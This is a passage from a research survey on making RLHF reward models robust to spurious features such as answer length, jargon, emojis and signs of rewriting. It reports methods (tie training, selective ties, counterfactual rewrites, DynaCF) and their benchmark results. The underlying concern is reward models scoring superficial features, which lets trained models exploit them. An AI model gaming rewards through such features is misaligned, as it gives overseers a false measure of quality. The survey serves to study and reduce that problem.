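One-sided pairs can also teach a model to detect which answers were rewritten. In the correction by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the answer that GPT-4o rewrote always loses, so the model could learn signs of rewriting as a spurious feature. Crome's rewrites win when they improve an answer and lose when they make it worse, which should reduce that risk. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related problem in preference pairs written by a single pair of models. Accuracy on the training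 preferences rose without a matching improvement in the language model, which the paper attributes to systematic signals other than the intended preference.

Scores on RewardBench hardly changed after the correction. After training on length, jargon and vagueness together, the models scored about 0.9% lower on average and chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time, which was still well above the rate for people.

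### Choosing which ties to use

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues tested ties on hotel recommendations generated by a program. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, while features such as the building's age only correlated with it. They chose pairs of nearly equal hotels that differed strongly in these spurious features and picked the winner at random, which has the same average effect as the tie loss.

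| Test data | Preferences only | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlations as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Correlations removed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Correlations reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) examines which ties help most. The researchers first trained a model on preferences alone, then ranked the possible ties by the difference between the model's two scores for each. In their theory, the expected benefit of a tie with a score difference of m is proportional to m·tanh(m/2), so ties with the largest differences come first. They tested the ranking with a one-billion-parameter model on hotel data with reversed correlations. Training with the 500 highest-ranked ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, where the number of emojis was the spurious feature, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

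Crome's filter already did something similar by keeping only ties where the plain reward model scored one answer clearly higher. The rule is riskier when the ties are imperfect, because a large score difference can mean either that the model relies on a spurious feature or that one answer really is better. In the hotel experiment, a program could copy the relevant features exactly, but a language model that rewrites an answer may accidentally change its quality. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties from natural preference data.

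Edited copies can also guide training without becoming training examples. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) removes features such as formatting and wordiness from the preferred answer and measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. If the change is large, the original pair counts for less in that training step. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, another test of reward models, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, the level of guessing, for a model with four billion parameters, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with eight billion. The measurements had to be repeated during training, because accuracy fell to 38.5% when they were made only once, before training began.

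Another approach changes the reward model instead of the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates relevant from spurious information inside the model, so that only the relevant part determines the score.

Ties also depend on the judgment of whoever decides that two answers are equally good. In a discussion of their post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, the researchers who ran the first hotel experiment accept that ties cannot correct a mistake that even careful judges make. Ties can still reduce a model's reliance on features that impress only hasty judges.
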